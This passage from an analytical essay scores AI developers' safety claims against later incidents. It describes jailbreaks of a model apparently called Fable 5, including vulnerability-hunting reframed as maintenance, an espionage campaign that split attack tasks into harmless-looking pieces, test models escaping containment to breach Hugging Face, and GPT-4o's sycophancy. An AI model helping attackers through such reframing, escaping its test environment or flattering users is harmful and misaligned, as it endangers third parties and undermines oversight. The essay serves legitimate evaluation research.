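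The more plausible reading of "hold up for several days" is that experts would need several days to find a universal jailbreak. The results at launch were consistent with that. UK AISI hadn't found one in its first two days or so, and Trajectory Labs had failed to find one with another technique in about five days. If Anthropic instead meant that there would be no harmful answers at all, evidence in the same document showed that the claim was already false when it was published.

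### The bypass and the order

Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic said the jailbreak was not real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The more important claim came on the evening of Thursday 11 June, when Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied mostly on unnamed sources.

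Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That afternoon the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

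Amazon's paper hasn't been made public, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. As she describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the job as ordinary maintenance. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

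### Anthropic's case and the government's

Anthropic replied the same evening that the bypass was narrow and not universal. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. The company had conceded at launch that some jailbreaks would exist. It argued that if a narrow one were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

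Later tests supported the comparison with other models. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Moussouris argued that the technique was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and check the repair.

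The government never published its reasons in detail, so this account of its position relies mainly on what officials and their associates told reporters. Sources told Axios that Amazon had shown it could reach parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. One source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic "overly confident" and said it had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. An official said other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos's level.

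There is a reasonable argument for the order. Fable 5 gave help that its classifiers were supposed to block. In Anthropic's own tests, the underlying model was also at least as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had considered too dangerous for general access two months earlier. A narrow bypass can also lead to a wider one. UK AISI's testers had gone from getting single answers to getting several steps of an attack in about two days, so an official who waited for proof of a universal jailbreak might have acted too late. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

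Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and Anthropic was challenging this in court. Some observers therefore saw the order as punishment. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the model, ran the comparison with weaker models itself and chose the outside expert who saw the paper.

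### Four failure rules, three verdicts

Whether Amazon's finding was a miss depends almost entirely on the failure rule.

| What counts as a failure | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 gives any help that its classifiers should block | Amazon's researchers obtained some | Miss |
| A bypass gives more hacking help than Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 found the same flaws | Correct reassurance so far |
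| Somebody finds a universal jailbreak | None known by 30 June | Correct reassurance so far |
| An easy bypass spreads before Anthropic can stop it | The order cut off access first | Unscorable |

Under the first rule, Anthropic would have broken a promise it had explicitly declined to make. The second rule seems fairest because it relies on a claim that Anthropic made before the event and that others could test. By that rule, Amazon's finding does not count as a miss.

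But the evidence for the second verdict is limited, because Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 flaws that weaker models could also find, so their results couldn't have shown an advantage over those models. The same bypass might have worked on harder problems. A better test would use tasks on which stronger and weaker models perform differently, such as Anthropic's Firefox test, where Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a working exploit in 88% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 9%. If Fable 5 with the bypass had also scored about 9%, the result would have been stronger support for the claim. Anthropic reported no such test in its post on the redeployment.

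The third verdict is weak too, because the public had Fable 5 for less than four days before the shutdown. For the next 18 days, only red teams could still attack the model. Anthropic then changed the safeguards, so a scorer should treat the claim about the June version as censored from 12 June.

We can also try to score the order as a warning, but the letter to Anthropic gave no specifics. If officials feared that Fable 5 would give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, the evidence published so far suggests a false alarm. If they had other evidence, or feared what the technique might lead to, we can't score the warning.

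### The new classifier, and a rule that moved

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to Anthropic, researchers at the testing centre of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

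In June, Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. If the 99% figure for the new classifier is right, the first part looks wrong, although blocking one technique doesn't show that the classifier would block a slightly different one. The classifier's extra false alarms support the second part.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), on which it was working with partners including Amazon. The score depends on four things:

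- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily somebody could find or obtain it

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion scores zero overall. Amazon's finding would presumably score zero, based on Anthropic's evidence.

A scale like this would have been very useful on 9 June, but a scorer can't use it to settle the June dispute because the company whose claim is in question drafted it after the event. The scale also measures a jailbreak against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. That makes sense for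 deciding what to fix first, but in a backtest it would lower the scores of old failures as other models improved. The scorer should instead compare each jailbreak with the tools available when it was discovered.

What counts as acceptable use has also changed. Anthropic explained in its system card of 1 September that the next version, Fable 5.1, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Someone who applied the September policy to the June events might conclude that there had been no restriction to bypass.

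### The espionage campaign that used Claude Code

Nobody has shown that an attacker did any harm in the Fable case, but a campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025 had real victims. The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. Anthropic's announcement didn't link the campaign to one version of the model, so it is difficult to choose which safeguard claim to compare with it. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released on 22 May 2025, are the obvious candidates, though Anthropic had also released Opus 4.1 in August.

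In the May system card, Anthropic judged that the two models did not show catastrophically risky cybersecurity abilities. It based this judgment largely on hacking exercises, in which the models did better than earlier ones. The company also tested whether the models would refuse malicious coding requests. Its safety policy set no formal threshold for hacking ability at the time.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few important decisions. The attackers got Claude to help by splitting the operation into tasks that looked harmless and posing as a security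 firm doing defensive tests. Claude sometimes hindered them by inventing login details or presenting public information as secret.

The campaign can't be scored against the May judgement about catastrophic risk. Breaking into a handful of organisations is serious, but it isn't obviously a catastrophe, and Anthropic hadn't said what would count as one. If Anthropic had claimed that Claude's safeguards would stop state-backed hackers from using it to break into companies, the campaign would have clearly disproved that claim. The card's refusal results were narrower and covered only what the models did with a set of test requests.

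Anthropic's later risk categories wouldn't make such an attack much easier to score. In the June 2026 card, Anthropic places Mythos 5 in the lower of two tiers for cyber risk. Models in this tier still depend on people to complete large operations, whereas models in the upper tier can run them entirely alone and develop new methods. A repeat of the 2025 campaign with Mythos 5 would be consistent with the lower tier, since people made some of the decisions in that campaign.

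The length of the outcome window matters here too. A 90-day window from 22 May ended on 20 August, before Anthropic had noticed anything. A 180-day window would have included the public disclosure, which came five days before that window's end.

I think we can learn more from the campaign about the tests than about whether the claim was true. A model can refuse every openly malicious request and still help an attacker who asks for one harmless-looking piece at a time. Anthropic's automated attacker was splitting up tasks this way by June 2026, so the tests at least covered the method by then.

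### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a jailbreak that still worked

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was still vulnerable in May 2026 to a jailbreak already known from its predecessor. This was probably a failure of safety testing in the everyday sense. But it counts as a miss only if DeepSeek had claimed beforehand that the model resisted known jailbreaks, or something close to that; otherwise the case can't be scored.

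The case still suggests a simple baseline, which is to predict that any jailbreak that worked on a developer's last model will work on the next one. A scorer could register that forecast for every release, try the old jailbreaks on launch day, and track how often the forecast was correct.

The baseline would have failed for Fable 5, at least for single requests. One of Anthropic's outside testers tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on the model, using single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic reports that none worked. The baseline would probably do better with developers who don't test old attacks against new models, and the forecast could allow for that by using each developer's own record.

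### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test with their safety filters off. The breach therefore can't contradict a claim about how a released model behaves with its safeguards on.

The OpenAI breach bears on a containment claim, which is a claim that a model under test can't reach anything outside its test environment. A single escape is enough to refute such a claim. The claim date is the day somebody relied on the claim to start the test, and the window runs until the test ends. If OpenAI recorded before the test that the environment was isolated, and went ahead on that basis, the breach was a miss. If the company only assumed this, there is no dated claim and the case is unscorable, even though the containment failed.

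A containment claim would also rest on different evidence from that in most system cards, because refusal rates don't measure whether a network is sealed. A scorer would want to know which outside connections the environment allowed, who had tried to break out of it, and how quickly staff would notice an escape. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, which suggests that noticing an escape quickly was a weak point.

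Severity needs recording too. While testing Mythos 5.1, an outside partner of Anthropic saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but under the rule that one escape is enough, it would count the same as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Two warnings: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Most of the cases so far are reassurances. The best-known early warning about a language model came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. OpenAI released only a small version and withheld the largest because it worried that people might use it to produce misleading news, spam or abuse. Its evidence for this risk was mainly the quality of the model's writing, since nobody had seen such a model misused at scale.

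OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model on 5 November 2019. It wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. Its research partners had found that people considered the model's text fairly convincing and that extremists could adapt the model to their purposes. There was therefore some evidence for OpenAI's warning about the model's capabilities, but almost none that people were misusing them.

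OpenAI's 2019 warning about misuse of GPT-2 can't be scored, because it described what people could do with the model without giving a probability or a date. Many people have called it a false alarm, but the absence of misuse up to November mostly concerned the smaller versions. Because OpenAI eventually lifted the restriction, anyone could then look for the harm it had warned about, which is impossible when a model is never released.

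Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 rested on much stronger evidence. The company cited a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws without help. In its own tests, UK AISI found continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview remained the only model to have completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's simulations have no active defenders, so they may overstate what the model could do to a well-run network.

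*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, concluded that the jump in exploiting flaws was real, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Results that Anthropic published the same month fit this quite well. With safeguards off, Mythos Preview turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 71% of trials, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. The two models were closer on a test of locating known flaws from a description, where Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.8 scored 78%.

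I would therefore judge the warning about exploitation correct and the one about finding flaws unresolved. The warning that general access would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards can't be scored, because nobody has tried general access without them. Fable 5 doesn't test that warning, since it came with new safeguards.

Models from other developers may provide a test. Luta Security's Moussouris predicted in June that many foreign models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would match Fable and Mythos within months. If one does and circulates without safeguards, a scorer could check whether serious attacks increase. The test would be imperfect because defenders will have spent those months using Mythos to fix flaws.

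### Why these cases can't give a miss rate

A failure rate calculated from the verdicts above wouldn't mean much. These cases were included because they became famous, and safety claims become famous mostly when something seems to have gone wrong.

Suppose developers make 200 safety claims, and ten of them fail. Reporters cover 90% of the failures and 2% of the claims that hold. On average, a collection built from the news would contain nine failures and about four claims that held, so about 70% of its claims would have failed, compared with 5% of all the claims made. We could correct for this if we knew the two coverage rates, but nobody knows them, and they surely depend on the developer and on how hard people searched for a failure.

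There are also many more claims than a reader would guess from the news. Moshood and colleagues found 56 in parts of two system cards. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long, and the dispute in June was about a few sentences in it.

Counting famous cases would also make more open developers look worse. Anthropic accounts for half of the cases here, partly because it publishes specific claims and itself disclosed the espionage campaign. A developer that makes no claims has no failed claims to count, even if an old jailbreak still works on its new model. The cases also all involve attackers, escapes or fears of misuse, so they leave out other failures, such as a chatbot that flatters its users.

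To get a miss rate, a scorer has to choose the claims by a rule that ignores outcomes. For safeguards, that means including every claim in the chosen system cards that a bypass could contradict. Most of these claims have probably never been the subject of a news story.

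## Problems in ordinary use that release tests missed

A model can also fail people who aren't trying to get around its safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model's answers sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing users. Most of the company's pre-release tests had looked good.

### The GPT-4o update

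OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies as an extra reward in training, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

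Before launch, the company ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, which it calls offline evaluations. These covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

Some expert testers who chatted with the model said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't yet become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

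The results were good but the testers were uneasy, and OpenAI launched the new version because users had reacted well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from feedback and usage that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

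A backtest of system cards would leave this case out. OpenAI describes its safety testing in system cards for big launches, but it expected this update to be subtle and didn't proactively announce it. So although this is one of the best-documented failures, there was no public safety claim for it to contradict.

### Unmeasured, badly measured or outweighed?

Release tests can fail to stop a problem because nobody measured it, somebody measured it badly, or somebody noticed a warning but others gave more weight to good news. OpenAI's account contains some evidence of each, but the strongest evidence is that nobody tested for sycophancy.

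The A/B test was a bad measurement, at least if OpenAI took it as evidence of good behaviour. It recorded ratings, preferences and usage patterns. Training had just rewarded the model for good ratings, so a test that relied partly on the same ratings was likely to share the flaw, and a more sycophantic model might even have done better. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

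OpenAI overruled a warning, but the warning was vague. A manager who hears that a model feels slightly off doesn't know what to look for. OpenAI's own account, written after the event, is also the only public evidence of how clear the warning was, because the company published neither the test results nor the testers' notes.

It would help to know how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The testers' unease deserved a lot of weight if they had complained only about this one, but little if they had complained about all of them. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on such signals even when A/B tests look good. It could test this policy by recording the testers' verdict before each launch and checking later whether it was right, counting false alarms as well as correct warnings.

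We can't tell whether a sycophancy test would have caught the problem in April, but the results of a test that OpenAI introduced later that year roughly matched the change in live use. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the figures from the GPT-5 system card. On a fixed set of messages, the main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. In early live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. This is a single comparison with preliminary data.

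### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Four months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged a different weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). It said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened.

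OpenAI wrote the post after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says a court has since combined several lawsuits about mental health and ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. A scorer should treat the allegations as unproven for now, but the evidence may eventually include full conversations that outsiders would otherwise never see.

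Long conversations are riskier than short ones even if the safeguards don't weaken. Suppose a safeguard fails in 0.1% of replies, independently each time. The chance of at least one failure in a conversation of 200 replies is 18%. If the failure rate instead rises steadily from 0.1% at the start to 1% at the end, the chance is about 67%. A test of only the opening replies would find a failure rate of 0.1% in both cases.

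OpenAI's earlier tests were static. The model wrote one reply to a fixed prompt or dialogue, and a grader judged it. Even with a long dialogue, such a test can't show how the model's own replies might gradually steer a conversation.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard release tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the new tests' results for the 15 August version of GPT-5, which the company had released before the tests existed. That version gave acceptable replies in 27% of the mental health cases and 51% of the emotional reliance cases. An updated version from 3 October scored 93% and 98%.

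OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so the results don't mean that the August version failed three out of four people in distress. Such tests can also exaggerate progress, because they focus on the old models' weaknesses and may miss the new model's. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also gives estimates from live traffic, which we can compare with the test results.

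| Topic | Fall in bad replies on the test | Estimated fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergencies | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% |

The test figures are calculated from the published scores. They show the right direction of change for all three topics but overstate the improvement for the two new ones. The live estimates are uncertain too, because these conversations are rare and hard to detect. The self-harm estimate also reflects safeguards that OpenAI added outside the model.

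The tests then became longer and less static. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that by November they typically used very long conversations containing bad replies from past models. It gives the August version of GPT-5 a score of 69% on emotional reliance, up from the 51% reported sixteen days earlier. The model was the same, so the test or its grading must have changed.

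Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in 2026, OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that graders now check every reply instead of only the last one. Researchers outside OpenAI have built multi-turn tests of sycophancy, including *FIGS* (2026) and *SPINE* (2026).

These results give the share of acceptable replies, which doesn't show how many conversations contained a bad one. GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable replies 91.3% of the time in the simulated self-harm conversations. If each conversation had 20 replies and the bad ones occurred independently, 84% of conversations would contain at least one. If all the bad replies fell in the same few conversations, only about 9% would. Neither figure would apply to ordinary use because the simulated users were deliberately difficult, but a developer could easily report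 the share of conversations with a bad reply alongside the share of acceptable replies.

Some risks appear only across separate conversations, when a harmless-looking request follows signs of distress in an earlier chat. In May 2026 OpenAI began describing tests for this. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% across conversations and by 50% within long ones. The report doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

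By August, OpenAI was running its safety tests at its models' lowest reasoning setting, to match the vast majority of use. It had also added its first tests specifically for users under 18.

### What reviews of safety tests have found

Static tests like OpenAI's are common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 published safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method. It found that 68% test isolated, single-turn exchanges and 81% test only risks that their designers already knew about. A fixed list of known risks would have missed calculator hacking when it first appeared. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as indicative.

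They also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and just 14 of those have a principled basis for the dividing lines. Halving a failure rate therefore may not halve the harm, since the remaining failures could be the worst ones.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by how often people make the kind of request it tests. In one example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. In the WildChat collection, about 0.05% of queries concern self-harm and 0.14% are hateful or toxic. Multiplying gives about 1.1 and 6.9 failures per 100,000 queries, so the estimated difference in use is sixfold, compared with twofold on the benchmark. The estimate holds only if the model refuses real requests as often as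 test requests, which is doubtful. But the result is a forecast that someone with access to the logs could check.

The same team applied a more elaborate version to US teenagers. They estimated that ChatGPT shows too little empathy or understanding in 4.2% of these teenagers' conversations about non-suicidal self-injury, or roughly 100,000 conversations a month. The researchers present this estimate as an illustration. It depends on assumptions about how often teenagers seek this kind of help, and nobody has compared it with real conversations.

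In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", but the data needed to measure it are often missing. They find that harms from AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Without those data, nobody can calculate how often release tests miss such harms.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality* between November 2025 and January 2026. Those with industry experience said they relied on internal red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, rather than published benchmarks, to judge deployed systems. Several didn't know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. Only one regularly updated his, and he gave each set of questions an expiry date because he expected AI models to learn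 published questions during training.

Five interviews can't show how common these views are. Li and colleagues recruited the participants through their own professional networks and social media, and four of the five worked in industry at the time. The participants' benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, so we can learn little from the interviews about tests for hacking or biological weapons. People may also exaggerate how careful they are when describing their own work. The study is useful mainly for its explanation that benchmarks go out of date because their developers rarely hear what happens in real use and have little incentive to keep them current.

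### How the software around a model changes its score

Most benchmarks test a model on its own, but companies often run models inside a scaffold, which is software that might split up a task, give the model tools or have a second copy check its work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and in three simple scaffolds, on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and how well models judge which requests to refuse. He registered the main design in advance and scored 60,112 answers.

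Two of the scaffolds had little effect on average, each lowering the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points from 75.9%. In one, the model reasoned in steps and could use simple tools. In the other, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, had the model divide a question into parts, answer them separately and combine the results. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

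The average hides large differences between models. The table leaves out Gemini 3 Pro, which has no usable sycophancy results.

| Model | Safe answers, tested directly | Safe answers, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% |

Llama 4 ranked last of these five models when tested directly but second in the map-reduce scaffold. On the sycophancy questions alone, the scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

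Part of the drop probably comes from the benchmarks' question format. Three of the four are multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually lost the answer options when it divided a question. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, four of the five models he tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. Real users seldom supply a list of possible answers, so the scaffold may do less harm in ordinary use than these scores suggest.

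Question format made a big difference even without map-reduce. In a smaller experiment, five models resisted sycophancy in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers but 53.3% of open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 came first on multiple-choice questions and Opus 4.6 on open-ended ones. A language model graded the open-ended answers but not the multiple-choice ones, so some of the gap may come from the grading.

Gringras mainly used Opus 4.6 to build the test software, which is a conflict because it was also one of the models tested. Map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points when Opus 4.6's results were excluded. The study used basic scaffolds instead of commercial products and didn't test for dangerous capabilities. Even so, the results are a good reason to specify the software around the model when making a safety claim. A bare model's score is weak evidence about a product that breaks questions up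 before passing them to the model, so a failure in that product wouldn't necessarily contradict the score.

### When incidents are a fair test of a benchmark

Benchmark developers can reply that they never meant to forecast incidents. The developers Li and colleagues interviewed said that benchmarks are for measuring progress, comparing models and holding companies to account. Other benchmarks are for finding weaknesses. A benchmark can be useful for these purposes even if it can't predict how many incidents will happen.

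OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty, so scores on them don't measure how often real conversations go wrong. It would be unfair to count it against OpenAI that far fewer than 73% of real mental health conversations went wrong in August 2025.

The reply is weaker when somebody uses a benchmark to predict which of two models will be safer for users, because rates from real use can contradict that prediction. In November 2025, OpenAI published both benchmark results and rates from real use for two versions of GPT-5.1, each compared with the model it replaced.

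| Topic and model | Release test | Early live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, Instant | slightly worse | slightly better, low confidence |
| Mental health, Thinking | better | slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Instant | slightly worse | worse, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Thinking | slightly worse | better, high confidence |

The tests and live traffic agreed in two of the four cases, and the only high-confidence live result contradicted the test. Four comparisons are far too few to judge the tests. But OpenAI's Challenging Prompts did little better in Williams and colleagues' study, correctly predicting the direction of 7 of the 13 large changes.

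A model may improve in typical conversations while getting worse in the hardest ones, so both columns could be right. A scorer should check a claim about hard cases against other hard cases, and a claim about typical use against a random sample of traffic. The comparison also has to use the same scaffold, because two models can rank differently under different scaffolds.

A fairer way to judge a test that looks for weaknesses is to start from the failures people discovered later and ask which of them the test was supposed to detect. Counting incidents doesn't work, because a developer who fixes a problem also prevents the incidents that would have confirmed it. For example, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o turned out to be sycophantic, which should count against any sycophancy test it had passed but not against a bias test.

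It is fair to judge a developer's release tests as a set, whatever each test was for, because the developer relies on the whole set when it decides to launch. In April 2025, OpenAI's maths and coding tests measured what they were meant to measure, but the full set missed a problem that became obvious within two days of the full rollout. OpenAI had treated the good results from the set as a reason to go ahead.

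## What drug approval, spaceflight, certification and banking records show

Drug regulators, NASA, security certifiers and banks have checked their safety or risk claims against later events for decades. All of them ran into difficulties that a backtest of AI claims will also face, and some found ways around these difficulties.

### Warnings added to approved drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs based on clinical trials and keeps collecting evidence after doctors start prescribing them. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the agency approved from 2001 to 2010, including 183 conventional drugs and 39 biologics (medicines made from living cells). Follow-up lasted until February 2017, with a median of 11.7 years.

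They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and public FDA safety communications. Seventy-one of the medicines (32%) had at least one of these events. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings, 59 communications and 3 withdrawals.

Among the medicines that turned out to have a problem, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. A scorer who stopped looking after two and a half years would have missed about three quarters of them.

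Events were 3.8 times as frequent for psychiatric drugs as for others, after adjustment for the study's other factors. They were 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early signs of benefit, and 1.9 times as frequent for biologics and for drugs it approved close to its deadline. Drugs that the agency reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many events as the rest, so haste may not explain the deadline result. Perhaps easy cases go through quickly and doubtful ones take until the deadline.

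All these factors were known on the day of approval, so a forecaster could have used them without leakage. But the associations come from these 222 medicines, so someone would have to test the factors on a later group of medicines to show that they predict anything.

### Why a new warning doesn't make the approval wrong

The FDA approves a drug when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks on the evidence so far. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 3,000 people, but it would affect about 100 in a million patients. Duke University (2019) notes in a paper on safety labelling that the FDA also learns about new side effects when people unlike those in the trials take the drug. A new warning adds to the known risks, but the benefits may still outweigh them.

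The failure rate therefore depends on which claim we score. If the claim is that the FDA had already identified every serious risk, about a third of the approvals failed. If the claim is that the benefits outweigh the risks, the clearest failures are the three withdrawals, or 1.4%. That figure may be too low, since a drug can stay on the market even if its risks outweigh its benefits.

Nobody knows what the rate of safety events found after approval ought to be. Downing said in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) that the analysis couldn't show whether regulators were finding the "right number" of events. Caleb Alexander, a drug safety researcher at Johns Hopkins who wasn't involved in the study, told KQED this was "the million-dollar question." A very low rate could mean that approvals are careful, that monitoring is poor, or that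 the FDA requires such long trials that patients wait years for useful drugs.

The rate of later safety actions depends heavily on which events are counted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%. This is more than twice the earlier rate, but it also includes ordinary additions to the warnings on a label. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, though over a shorter follow-up.

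The drugs that did well after approval were more likely to receive new warnings, probably because more patients took them, and for longer. Of the 33 that the FDA converted to full approval, 26 received ordinary new warnings, compared with 3 of the 11 that left the market. Nine of the 36 drugs with safety actions later gained accelerated approval for further uses, so the FDA evidently still considered them useful.

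Search effort probably mattered too. For 13 of the drugs, the follow-up studies that the FDA required as a condition of accelerated approval had to include safety analyses. Twelve of these drugs later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring helps find harms. The FDA may also have required safety analyses for the drugs it was most concerned about, in which case some of the difference arose because those drugs were more dangerous.

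### The Space Shuttle: 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 12?

NASA flew 135 Space Shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Before the Challenger accident, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, described these estimates in an appendix to its report.

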